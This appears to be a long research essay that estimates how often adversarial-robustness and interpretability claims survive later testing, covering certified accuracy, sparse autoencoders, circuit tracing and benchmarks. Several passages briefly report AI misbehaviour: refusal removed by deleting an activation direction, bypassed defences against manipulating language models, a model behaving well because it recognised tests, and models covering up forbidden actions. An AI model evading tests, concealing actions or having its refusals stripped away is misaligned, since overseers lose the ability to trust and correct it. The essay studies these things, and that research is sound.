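In 2019 a peer-reviewed paper reported the 66.9% given above for bilateral adversarial training. No network reached that level on a retest until 2023, so anyone who believed the announcement overestimated the field's progress by four years. Forecasters made public predictions about this score in 2021.

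Progress has also slowed. The best score rose by nearly 22 points from 2018 to 2020 and by about 8 from 2020 to 2024. The board lists nothing newer than 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the board's top network first. That network was trained with 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, so part of the earlier progress came from data and computation that would be expensive to scale up again. Researchers may also have shifted their attention to language models, in which case the slowdown is weak evidence about what is possible.

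Even a retested score is an average, and some inputs are much weaker than others, so a good score doesn't show how a network performs in the worst cases. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) deliberately mislabeled 1% of the training pictures, choosing ones that the network was likely to find difficult. They then tested whether small changes to those pictures could make the network give the right label. For a network with standard adversarial training, this worked on 91.10% of the pictures whose wrong label the network had learned, whereas ordinary attacks fooled it on 36.82% of ordinary pictures. They chose the mislabeled pictures for their weakness, so this result doesn't refute the published robust accuracy.

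### Certified accuracy is lower but more durable

Certified accuracy at 8/255 is little more than half of the best robust accuracy. It has also grown slowly, with ReLU networks gaining 3.6 points between 2020 and 2026. SortNet, from 2022, does better because its design limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls methods of that family the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" at 8/255.

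For networks trained with certification in mind, proven robustness is usually close to actual robustness. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) compares three such networks, whose certified accuracy is between 34.6% and 35.3%. Their accuracy under attack is between 34.8% and 35.7%, so at most 0.4 points remain unproved. The training limits them because it lowers ordinary accuracy so much that they label only about half of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 93.68% for the leader on RobustBench.

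Randomised smoothing can certify networks that are far too large for a verifier. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) applied it to CIFAR-10 and to ImageNet, which has much larger photographs. The method classifies many copies of a picture, each with different random noise added to the pixels, and takes the most common label as the answer. A small change to the picture shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can change only a limited share of the labels. If the most common label leads by enough, no small change can overturn it.

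With normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, the answer stays the same for any change shorter than

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Here p₁ is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, p₂ is the probability for the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) also describes a conservative version, which assumes that the runner-up gets all the remaining probability. The formula then shortens to R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p₁). If colour values run from 0 to 1, with σ = 0.25 and p₁ = 0.9, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

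This radius can't go straight into the table because it measures the total length of a change (the square root of the sum of squares) rather than the largest change to any one value. Moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a length of 8/255 × √3072, or 1.74. Certifying that radius with σ = 0.25 would require the winning label to appear on all but about two in a trillion noisy copies. Sampling can't establish this. Even if 100,000 copies all got the same label, that would support a radius of only about 0.95 at 99.9% confidence. More noise extends the radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise.

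A headline about "certified robustness" is uninformative unless it states how the size of the changes is measured. One network in the 2025 comparison has a certified accuracy of 70.6% for changes with a total length of 36/255. When every colour value may move by up to 8/255, its accuracy under attack is 21.0%. Certificates from smoothing also rest on samples, so each has a small chance of being wrong. Careful authors therefore call the result "approximate certified accuracy".

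Certificates have held up better than reported accuracy under attack, although they should be easier to refute. As Jung and Szyller point out, a single counterexample refutes a certificate, while a robust accuracy of 60% allows for many failures. Croce and Hein tested a network for handwritten digits with a reported accuracy of 96.38% under attack and a certified accuracy of 93.32%. In their test, its accuracy under attack fell to 93.96%, still above the certified figure. On RobustBench, the certified ReLU network from 2020 has an accuracy of 32.64% under attack and a certified accuracy of 32.24%.

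The evidence is weaker than it looks because Athalye and colleagues excluded provable defences, and none of the thirteen defences in the 2020 study came with a certificate. Verifiers also have bugs, as described in the previous section, but the known false proofs came from specific faults that developers can fix.

Claims that one certified training method beats another have held up less well. *CTBENCH* (2024) reran the main methods with equally careful tuning. Almost all of them did better than in their original papers, and the advantage of the newer ones shrank considerably. So a forecaster can trust a certified figure as a minimum but doubt that the latest method is the reason for it.

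### A base rate for robustness claims

The chance that a robustness claim holds up depends heavily on the standard used. Only one of the 49 networks in the AutoAttack study matched or exceeded its reported score when retested, but 36 (73%) lost no more than 10 points. Including the nine random networks lowers that share to 38 of 58, or about two in three.

If a team reports 60% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from its own attack, a forecaster might estimate the probability that an independent retest will find at least 55%. Fifteen of the 25 comparable networks lost 5 points or less, so a probability of 60% is a sensible start. If the score would also be a record, the probability should be lower, perhaps 35%, because only one of the five highest claims survived. Five cases are too few to justify going down to 20%. If RobustBench's organisers have already run AutoAttack on the network, a probability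 of 90% or more is reasonable, unless the gain comes from an add-on.

How strongly a high score indicates that a network is robust depends mostly on which attack was used and who ran it. A fragile network can easily score well against a weak attack, but hardly ever does against a strong attack run by outsiders.

These rates come from image classifiers, but language models have the same problem. In 2025 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues retested twelve defences against the manipulation of language models, and got past most of them far more often than attacks had in the original tests.

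### Does the record carry over to interpretability?

Interpretability tests usually have no adversary. A researcher who reports that a feature responds to French text is describing typical inputs, not claiming that no one could find a counterexample. The largest drops in robustness above are therefore a poor guide to how interpretability results will hold up. Nearly every robustness score fell on retesting because errors in an attack can only raise the score. Rerunning an interpretability study can raise or lower the result, and the circuits mentioned earlier scored higher than reported.

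The reasons the tests were weak do apply to interpretability. Developers of defences chose which attacks to run, and interpretability researchers also choose their own tests. A supposed French feature may respond just as strongly to Italian, and a researcher who looks only at its strongest examples may never find out. As with a failed attack, readers can't tell from the published result that a test was missing.

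Developers tested their own robustness defences far more conscientiously in 2020 than in 2017, but all thirteen that others retested still failed. Scores became dependable once other people ran a common, easy-to-run test. An interpretability team's statement that it tried hard to refute its own finding therefore deserves some credit, but much less than an outside retest.

Interpretability claims most resemble robustness claims when researchers use interpretability to catch a model that might hide something. A probe for deception faces an adversary if a user tries to evade it, or if training happens to reward the model for evading it. The robustness record is a fair starting point for judging a claim that such a probe is reliable, and it gives about a one-in-three chance that the claim will collapse at its first serious outside test. Replication rates from psychology and machine learning are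 a better starting point for claims that only describe how a model usually works.

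## Interpretability claims since 2020 and what later work found

Interpretability has its own short and scattered replication record. Twelve well-known claims made between 2020 and 2026 have each since faced at least one serious test. Most of the original experiments held up, but the broader conclusions people drew from them held up much less well, so the narrow and broad claims should be judged separately.

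### Mechanisms that other people found again

Induction heads are probably the field's most dependable finding. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described them in 2022 as attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If a text has mentioned "Harry Potter" and the word "Harry" comes up again, an induction head raises the probability of "Potter". A head in an earlier layer first labels each position with the word before it, so "Potter" carries the label "Harry". The induction head, in a later layer, then attends to positions labelled with the current word and copies the words there. Anyone can check a model for induction heads by feeding it a random string of words twice and recording which positions each head attends to during the second copy. Researchers have found them in practically every language model they have tested that has two or more layers.

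The broad claim that induction heads might explain most in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, was partly right. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that they had direct evidence for small models but only correlations for large ones. In 2024 Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova switched off a small share of the induction heads in two larger models, and performance on abstract pattern tasks fell by up to about 32%. A year later Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt found that learning from examples depends mainly on a different kind of head, especially in larger models, although many heads of that kind start out as induction heads during training.

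A network that adds numbers gave the field its most complete explanation. In January 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. The network represents each number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), for a handful of frequencies w that are multiples of 2π/113. It then combines the two inputs with a school identity,

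cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

and gives each possible answer c a score that adds up cos(w(a + b − c)) over the frequencies. Every cosine in that sum reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. Removing the chosen frequencies destroyed the network's performance, and removing everything else did not.

Nobody has overturned this account, in which the network adds by rotating around a circle. But five months later Ziqian Zhong and colleagues trained similar networks and found that some of them learn a different procedure, depending on details of the design, so the account does not hold for networks in general.

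Later work sometimes makes a finding simpler and more convincing. In October 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello and recovered the state of the board from its activations. They needed a nonlinear probe to do this, because linear ones did badly. In March 2023, Nanda showed that a linear probe works well if it looks for "my piece" and "your piece" instead of black and white. The broader hope that models trained on sequences build coherent pictures of the world behind them has held up less well. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained a model on New York taxi routes. It nearly always proposed legal turns, but the street map implied by its routes contained roads that cannot exist.

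Andy Arditi and colleagues reported in June 2024 that refusal in 13 open chat models depends on a single direction, meaning a pattern of activity in the model that can be stronger or weaker. They found it by subtracting the average activity on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Anyone can test the claim on an open model by deleting the direction and checking whether the model then complies with harmful requests. Hobbyists have since deleted it from many models. In February 2025 Tom Wollschläger and colleagues found several independent directions that control refusal, so the claim of a single direction was too strong.

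The oldest case, and the hardest to judge, dates from March 2020, when Chris Olah and colleagues examined InceptionV1, an image classifier. They described neurons that detect curves and a circuit that detects cars by combining detectors for windows, body and wheels. They proposed that such features are the basic units of networks and that similar ones appear in different networks. Their account of the curve detectors has held up very well. In 2021 a group including several of the same researchers set the weights for a set of curve detectors by hand, using only their understanding of how the originals worked, and the handmade neurons behaved much like the originals.

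It is less clear whether the approach extends to other networks. Roland Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed people example images for 767 neurons in nine vision models and asked them to predict which of two new images each neuron would respond to more strongly. None of the newer models was easier to understand than InceptionV1. Many neurons in InceptionV1's late layers turned out to be polysemantic, and much of the field adopted superposition as the explanation. Cammarata disputes that explanation in an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*.

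### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In February 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues described causal tracing, a procedure for finding where a language model stores a fact such as the city the Space Needle is in. They added noise to the model's representation of "the Space Needle" until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original activity at one place at a time to see what brought the answer back. Restoring the middle layers at the last word of the subject had the strongest effect. They then developed a way to change the weights there, and the edited model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome even when they rephrased the question.

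Eleven months later, Peter Hase and colleagues edited facts at many different layers to test whether tracing shows where an edit will work. The strength of the tracing result at a layer was almost useless for predicting how well an edit there would work, and edits often succeeded in layers where tracing had found little. The original results, that tracing finds a fact and that editing at that spot changes it, were both sound. The mistake was to infer from them that tracing shows where to edit, which was the claim with a practical use.

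Finding out what a model believes is a more direct safety goal. In December 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to do it without labelled examples. They wrote each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and trained a probe to give the two versions probabilities that fit together. The probe minimises

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term keeps the probe from assigning 50% to every statement. Across ten sets of questions and six models, the method was on average about four percentage points more accurate than asking the model directly.

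Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed a year later that properties other than truth also satisfy these conditions. For any yes-or-no property h of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, a probe that outputs h for the "yes" version and 1 − h for the "no" version makes both terms exactly zero. Truth therefore scores no better on the training objective than any other such property. In one experiment, the team added the word "banana" to a random half of a set of texts and "shed" to the rest, and the probe often learned to detect which word had been added. These results refute the claim that the method finds what a model knows, though the accuracy figures that Burns and colleagues reported still stand.

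Later work undermined claims about automatic explanations of neurons fastest. In May 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a description of every neuron in GPT-2 XL, more than 300,000 in total. GPT-4 then used each description to predict when the neuron would fire, and the score measured how well the predictions matched the neuron's actual activity. More than 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI said that most scored poorly. Four months later Jing Huang and colleagues took descriptions with high scores and tested whether each neuron fires on the text described and on nothing else. They found many errors of both kinds, and little or no evidence that the neurons influenced the model's behaviour in the way the descriptions implied. Because they tested the same neurons in the same model, their results weakened the narrow claim about those neurons as well as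 the broader one.

In all three cases, the original researchers measured something real but related only indirectly to what readers cared about, and the later test checked the link between the two. A forecaster can often spot such an untested link on the day of the announcement by asking which experiment would distinguish the stated explanation from a more ordinary one, and whether anyone has run it.

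### One circuit, several scores

GPT-2 small completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In November 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice, some suppress the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name. The circuit on its own reproduced 87% of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John".

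To get a figure like the 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for their circuit, researchers have to switch off the rest of the model. They can replace a component's activity with its average over similar sentences or over general text, or with its activity on another sentence. They can remove whole attention heads or only the connections between them. In July 2024 Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders showed that a circuit's score depends heavily on these choices, and that the best circuit under one method isn't the best under another. The 87% is correct for the procedure Wang and colleagues used, but it doesn't measure how much of the behaviour the circuit explains in general.

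Other evidence is more favourable. In 2023 Jack Merullo and colleagues found the same circuit in the larger GPT-2 medium, where it shares about 78% of its heads with the circuit for a different task. Jatin Nainani and colleagues (2024) tested sentences on which the published algorithm should fail. The model still got them right, mostly using the same heads, so the published list of heads was more accurate than the explanation of what they do.

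### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders have attracted more effort since 2023 than any other interpretability technique. In October 2023 Anthropic used one to split 512 neurons of a one-layer model into more than 4,000 features, including some that respond to DNA sequences and legal language. In May 2024 the company extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet. When its researchers strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in nearly every answer. These demonstrations have held up, and other teams have trained autoencoders on many open models with similar results. The broader claim was that the features are the units the model itself computes with, so researchers could use them to detect and control what a model does.

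Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting the imperfect copies produced by the best autoencoders of the time into one layer made a model perform only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying circuits of features would require inserting autoencoders in several layers at once, which could degrade the model further. Bushnaq added that most papers obscured this by reporting errors on a linear scale, although the same increase in error matters far more when a model is already good.

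In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and, as a control, on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A random copy has learned nothing, so its features can't reflect learned concepts. For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 features, had a language model describe them, and tested whether the descriptions could identify the words that activated the features. In many settings, descriptions of features from the random copies did about as well as those from the trained models. Scores fell to near chance only in another control, which kept the trained model but gave it a new random code for a word each time the word appeared.

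In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while features in the random copies tended to keep responding to one word or a few. Heap and colleagues showed that a high average score can be nearly as likely without learned concepts as with them, so the likelihood ratio of such a score is close to 1. This doesn't show that the features of trained models are meaningless.

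Anthropic's 2023 study included a similar control, and its scores clearly separated trained one-layer models from random ones. Heap and colleagues also saw a clearer gap in their smallest models, but it narrowed as the models grew. A check that works on small models can fail on larger ones, and people usually want to use the technique on the largest models.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) studied the same question with artificial data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They made up 3,200 features, mixed about 20 of them at a time into lists of 100 numbers, and gave the lists to four leading types of autoencoder. Because they knew the true features, they could count how many each type recovered. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9%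 of the true features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, the fourth type recovered 99.9%, while one of the others recovered three out of 3,200. Autoencoders can therefore recover the true features, but reproducing the data well does not show that they have done so.

The same team also trained autoencoders on real language models while holding part of each autoencoder at or near random values. These restricted versions scored 0.87 for readability, against 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to a model's knowledge. But one of the three restrictions let each feature's direction move away from its random start as long as the cosine between the two (1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles) stayed at 0.8 or more. A direction at that limit can have a cosine of 0.6 with a learned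 direction, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the size used for the main model, typically have a cosine of about 0.02. That version could still learn a great deal, so its scores are weaker evidence against autoencoders than they would be if its directions had stayed random.

Practical tests did the most to weaken the broad claim about autoencoders. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's team published negative results and announced that it would give autoencoders lower priority. The team had expected a classifier built from readable features to cope better with unfamiliar inputs when detecting harmful intent, but on the whole it did worse than an ordinary probe. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, calls autoencoders "actually pretty great" for suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of, but finds that simpler methods work better when researchers already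 know which concept they want to detect or change. The broad claim has therefore partly survived for finding new explanations but failed for work on known concepts, which is the use at issue when an announcement concerns monitoring models for a known danger.

### Circuit tracing and the Jacobian lens

Circuit tracing, which Anthropic introduced in March 2025, uses related features to draw a graph of how a model reaches a particular answer. Anthropic reported at the time that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Goodfire repeated the method on GPT-2 small, training a replacement model with 589,824 features. On the war-years task, the most influential features did respond to larger numbers, and the replacement model's accuracy at predicting words was consistent with Anthropic's.

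The details matched the earlier circuit less well. One of the most influential features promoted high years almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 1762 as the end of a war that began in 1790. Another promoted smaller numbers, which works against the task. A third, which favoured even numbers after odd ones, also responded to phrases like "pros and cons" and has no clear counterpart in the earlier circuit. Goodfire chose its features from a graph of a single prompt and suggests that combining many prompts might give a cleaner picture. The narrow claim that tracing finds readable, relevant features held up, but it is still unclear whether the graphs show the computation itself or one of several possible descriptions of it.

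The most recent large claim is from July 2026. The Jacobian lens is a way of reading which words a model is close to saying at an intermediate layer. As Elie, in *J-space, open models*, describes the measurement, researchers nudge the model's activity at one layer and record how the final layer moves in response. The average response over many texts and positions is a matrix J. If h is the activity at that layer and U is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activity into a score for each word, the lens reads out

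scores = U · J · h

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) used this lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to argue that language models have a small set of representations that they can report, control and reason with, on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. They compared this with the difference between conscious and unconscious processing in people, but only in function, and took no position on whether models have experiences.

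The paper's claim became stronger in retelling. Anthropic's version for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), says that when a pattern is active, the model has a word "on its mind". Bergmann (2026) reports in *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI* that supporters and critics often took Anthropic to be saying that its models are conscious. A forecaster who relied on such accounts would have been judging a claim that the paper does not make.

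In October, within three months of the July paper, Anthropic reported that the average behind J gave equal weight to every position in a text, although some positions produce very noisy values. If 99 positions give a response of 1 and one gives 101, the average doubles to 2. Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey, who also co-wrote the July paper, sorted the activity into clusters, calculated a separate matrix for each, and combined the matrices with learned weights, which mostly served to discard the bad clusters. They also adopted an improvement from another variant, the R-lens, which makes readings of early layers more faithful. Their J++ lens detects the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens or the R-lens.

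If the new lens finds steps that the old one missed, a concept's absence under the old lens is weaker evidence than it seemed. The July findings that most need repeating are therefore those about what lies outside the workspace. The broad claim is still open. Elie's six experiments on open models addressed questions the paper had left unanswered, such as when the structure forms during training, but did not repeat its central tests. By late November there were so many variants of the lens that mischief (2026) wrote a guide to them, *the logit lens zoo*, which also points readers to a new benchmark for comparing such lenses.

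### Two teams change course

In December 2025 the interpretability group at Google DeepMind announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. Its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* expresses disappointment with the progress of ambitious work, "both from us and others", and lists obstacles that remained after years of effort. Autoencoders still have large reconstruction errors. When researchers switch off a component, the rest of the model compensates, which undermines the standard method for finding out what that component does. Most existing techniques also struggle with long chains of reasoning and tool use, which are part of the behaviour that now matters most.

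The group now chooses a measurable task that stands in for a real safety goal and tries the simplest method first. Its main example comes from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of alignment tests, largely because it had become good at recognising tests. According to Nanda, researchers took the difference in the model's activity between a prompt about being tested and one about talking to a real user, and subtracted it while the model ran. The misbehaviour rate rose to about 8%. This did not require a detailed understanding of the model, and sparse autoencoders did no better than the subtraction.

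Google DeepMind concedes that ambitious work might succeed with more time, and does not call it useless. Nanda, who leads the team, had been blunter in an interview earlier that year. Robert Wiblin summarized his view as being that the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead".

Anthropic made a similar shift a year later. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term programme to understand networks fully by breaking them down into readable components. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with basic research on how models think and generalise. The change was driven more by need than by disappointment. Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading that reasoning may catch less. Models have also attacked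 real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers need to find out why.

The two teams' changes of course should lower a forecast that researchers will fully explain a large language model by some date. They are better evidence than a press release because changing course means giving up on years of work, but urgent safety problems might have drawn both teams away even from a programme that was going well. Suppose a team would change course with probability 70% if the ambitious programme were failing and 30% if it were on track. The likelihood ratio is then 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, and one team's change lowers a forecast of 20% to about 10%. The second announcement should count for less than the first, because both teams had seen many of the same results and the same changes in AI models. The loss of researchers also directly reduces the chance of success, even if the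 programme was on track.

### The argument for continuing

Leo Gao responded to the pivot within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He argues that a safety method people do not understand may stop working without warning, and that future AI systems will differ so much from present ones that researchers need knowledge that carries over.

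Gao also disputes that ambitious work has stalled. The 2022 circuit for "Mary and John" consists of 26 whole attention heads with 64 channels each, 1,664 in all, and leaves out the model's neurons. Gao's team now explains behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The team's test is also somewhat harder, because it replaces everything outside the circuit with averages over general text instead of over similar sentences. This is progress on the weakness that Miller and colleagues had exposed. But the circuits come from different models, since Gao's team trains new ones from scratch to be easy to interpret. Gao thinks it should be possible to extend the method to existing models, and admits that neurons picked at random are much less readable than those in the chosen circuits.

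Gao writes in the essay that every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strictest tests the field can devise, so researchers use weaker ones. Gao sees this as good news, because researchers can use unbeaten tests to tell whether the field is improving. The use of weaker tests also gives forecasters a reason to check which test an announcement used.

One participant in the discussion below the essay objected that a model contains too much detail for a person to understand fully, and that anything less is pragmatic interpretability with a more ambitious name. Another replied that pragmatic tools are limited because training a model to remove the warning signs a probe detects may instead make those signs undetectable, and that a deeper explanation could be harder to evade. A mathematician asked whether researchers might explain a model's behaviour on every small group of inputs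 without ever being able to combine the explanations into one for the whole. Some of the features Goodfire found somewhat resemble this case, since they affect the answer only for a few starting years.

Opinions differed just as much on Google DeepMind's announcement. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a long-standing sceptic who had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of safety problems called the outcome entirely foreseeable. Another commenter objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories, and that a demand for results within ten years would have held them back. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, from the same month, falls between the two camps. It credits the pragmatists with keeping research tied to actual behaviour and data but finds something missing in both approaches.

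The disagreement matters less for two-year forecasts than its tone suggests, because neither camp predicts a full explanation of a leading model soon. Gao's nearest goal is a readable version of GPT-1, a model from 2018, and according to the essay, the present method cannot itself scale to the largest models.

### From twelve cases to a base rate

In the table, "weakened" means that later work on the same model cast doubt on part of the original result. "Partly" means that the broad claim held for some models or uses but not for others.

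| Claim | Made | Main later test | Months between | Narrow claim | Broad claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits in InceptionV1 | March 2020 | July 2023 | 40 | Held | Partly |
| Location of facts guides editing | February 2022 | January 2023 | 11 | Held | Failed |
| Induction heads | March 2022 | February 2025 | 35 | Held | Partly |
| Board inside an Othello model | October 2022 | March 2023 | 5 | Held | Partly |
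| "Mary and John" circuit | November 2022 | July 2024 | 20 | Weakened | Partly |
| Beliefs found without labels | December 2022 | December 2023 | 12 | Held | Failed |
| Modular addition | January 2023 | June 2023 | 5 | Held | Partly |
| Automatic neuron explanations | May 2023 | September 2023 | 4 | Weakened | Failed |
| Sparse autoencoders | October 2023 | January 2025 | 15 | Held | Partly |
| Single refusal direction | June 2024 | February 2025 | 8 | Held | Partly |
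| Circuit tracing | March 2025 | 2025 | A few | Held | Open |
| Jacobian lens | July 2026 | October 2026 | 3 | Held | Open |

Ten of the twelve narrow claims held up and none collapsed, a much better record than robustness scores have. Of the ten broad claims with a verdict, seven held up only in part and three failed.

With so few cases, the raw shares are too extreme, and zero out of ten doesn't mean that success is impossible. A common remedy is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count. This gives 11/14 (79%) for narrow claims. For broad claims, it gives 1/12 (8%) for surviving in full and 8/12 (67%) for surviving at least in part. Allowing for chance alone, the 90% ranges are still wide, at roughly 59% to 93% for narrow claims and 44% to 86% for at least partial survival of broad ones. The rate of full survival could plausibly be as high as 24%.

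The verdicts are also open to dispute. A more generous judge might count the modular-addition and Othello claims as surviving in full, because the researchers claimed little more than their experiments showed. That would raise the rate of full survival from 8% to 25%. A stricter judge would count sparse autoencoders as a failure, lowering partial survival from 67% to 58%. Readers often make a claim broader than the researchers did, so a forecast question that uses the researchers' own cautious wording should have a chance of "yes" well above 8%.

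Critics prefer to test claims that are both well known and doubtful, so the list probably contains more failures than a random sample of equally prominent work would. But well-known claims also tend to come from large teams that check their results carefully, and an ordinary preprint may hold up less well. Unpublished failed replications bias the record only toward success. A student who can't reproduce a circuit may assume the mistake is their own and move on, and conferences have little interest in publishing the attempt. The 79% figure is therefore more likely to be too high than too low, and 70% is a safer starting estimate for a little-known result on a single model.

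The twelve cases are also not independent. Anthropic produced four of them, and several assume that models store concepts as directions. If that assumption were badly wrong, a number of verdicts would change together, so the true uncertainty is wider than the ranges above.

Half of the main tests came within about ten months of the claim, and the slowest took more than three years. A forecaster who judges an announcement in its first few weeks will usually do so before its most informative test. That delay is likely to shrink. An AI model ran Elie's experiments almost on its own, and Elie, who is not an expert in the field, writes that they would never have happened otherwise. Tests run by AI also need checking, but as they become easier to run, a year without a successful outside test of a claim about open models should count against the claim more than it did in 2022.

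## What interpretability benchmarks measure and what they miss

Interpretability claims are slow to check, partly because the field long lacked a common benchmark like RobustBench. Researchers usually don't know the right explanation of a trained network, so they have nothing to check a proposed explanation against. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB* that researchers often compared new methods with old ones using ad hoc measures.

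Researchers can get around this in three ways. They can build a network whose circuit they already know and check whether a method recovers it. They can compare the method with simpler ones on a practical task. Or they can plant a flaw in a model and ask an auditor who doesn't know about it to find it. Five benchmarks of the first two kinds, InterpBench, RAVEL, SAEBench, AxBench and MIB, passed peer review at major conferences in 2024 and 2025. The 2026 results below first appeared as preprints or on company websites.

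### Networks with a known circuit

*InterpBench* (2024), by Rohan Gupta and colleagues, is a collection of 86 very small transformers trained to compute their answers through circuits chosen in advance. A method for finding circuits gives every connection in the network an importance score. The usual measure is the chance that a random connection inside the true circuit gets a higher score than a random one outside it, so guessing scores about 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. On these networks, a slow method that removes connections one by one did no better, statistically, than a fast one that estimates the effect of each removal from gradients.

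MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, includes one network of this kind, built for the "Mary and John" task. For ordinary models, which have no known circuit, Mueller and colleagues measure how much of the model's behaviour a proposed circuit reproduces:

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

Here m is the strength of the model's preference between two answers, and "empty" means that every component's activity is replaced with its activity on a different prompt. A large circuit can easily score well, so the team calculates f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and reports the area between the resulting curve and 1. A perfect method scores 0. Because the score covers all ten sizes, researchers can't report only the size at which a circuit looks best.

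The best methods score 0.02 or 0.03 on GPT-2 small, where lower is better, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. On hard school science questions, the best score for a model with 8 billion parameters is 0.18, compared with 0.74 for random circuits. These large differences are good evidence that the field has made progress at finding circuits.

Relying on a single score is risky. Measuring the exact effect of changing each connection gave the best result on GPT-2 small, but the same method scored 0.28, well below guessing, on the network with a known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran this slow method on too few examples, and that the effects of single connections may not predict the effect of changing many at once. Other possible explanations are that a circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour without being the one the model uses, or that artificial networks are a poor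 guide to natural ones. The last explanation would weaken the argument in *InterpBench* that a method which fails on these simple networks will also fail on the largest models.

### Changing one fact and leaving the others

RAVEL, which Jing Huang and colleagues published in 2024, tests whether a method can separate facts that a model stores together. A model that has read "Paris" has information about the city's country, continent and language. If certain features hold only the country, copying their values from a text about Tokyo should make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. A method that copies all the activity changes every fact at once, so it fails the tests in which the answer should stay the same.

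Mueller and colleagues included part of RAVEL in MIB. The table averages their results over two models and three facts about each city.

| What the researchers copied | Average over layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Directions trained to hold the fact | 65% | 73% |
| Selected neurons | 59% | 66% |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 56% | 62% |
| Selected principal components (main axes of variation) | 54% | 61% |
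| All activity | 48% | 58% |

The top method has an advantage because it learns its directions from labelled examples of the fact. The comparison between neurons and autoencoder features is fairer, since the team selected both with the same procedure. Autoencoder features did slightly worse than neurons here and no better overall on MIB's other tasks.

MIB's addition task shows why a low score can be hard to interpret. People add 17 and 25 by carrying a one, so if a model works the same way, removing the carry should change its answer from 42 to 32. No method could produce this change reliably, and results for one of the two models were at chance level. The methods may have missed the carry, or the models may not add this way.

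*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in the competition did better on this part of MIB by using nonlinear methods. Forecasters should treat such gains with caution, because Denis Sutter and colleagues showed the same year that a flexible enough nonlinear method can match almost any network to almost any algorithm. They should therefore check whether the winning method also "finds" the concept in a network with random weights.

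### Sparse autoencoders against simple methods

*AxBench* (2025), by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, tests whether a method can detect a concept in text and make a model write about it. An AI judge rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 on use of the concept, adherence to the user's instruction, and fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the whole score zero. This penalises a method that makes a model repeat the concept without answering the question.

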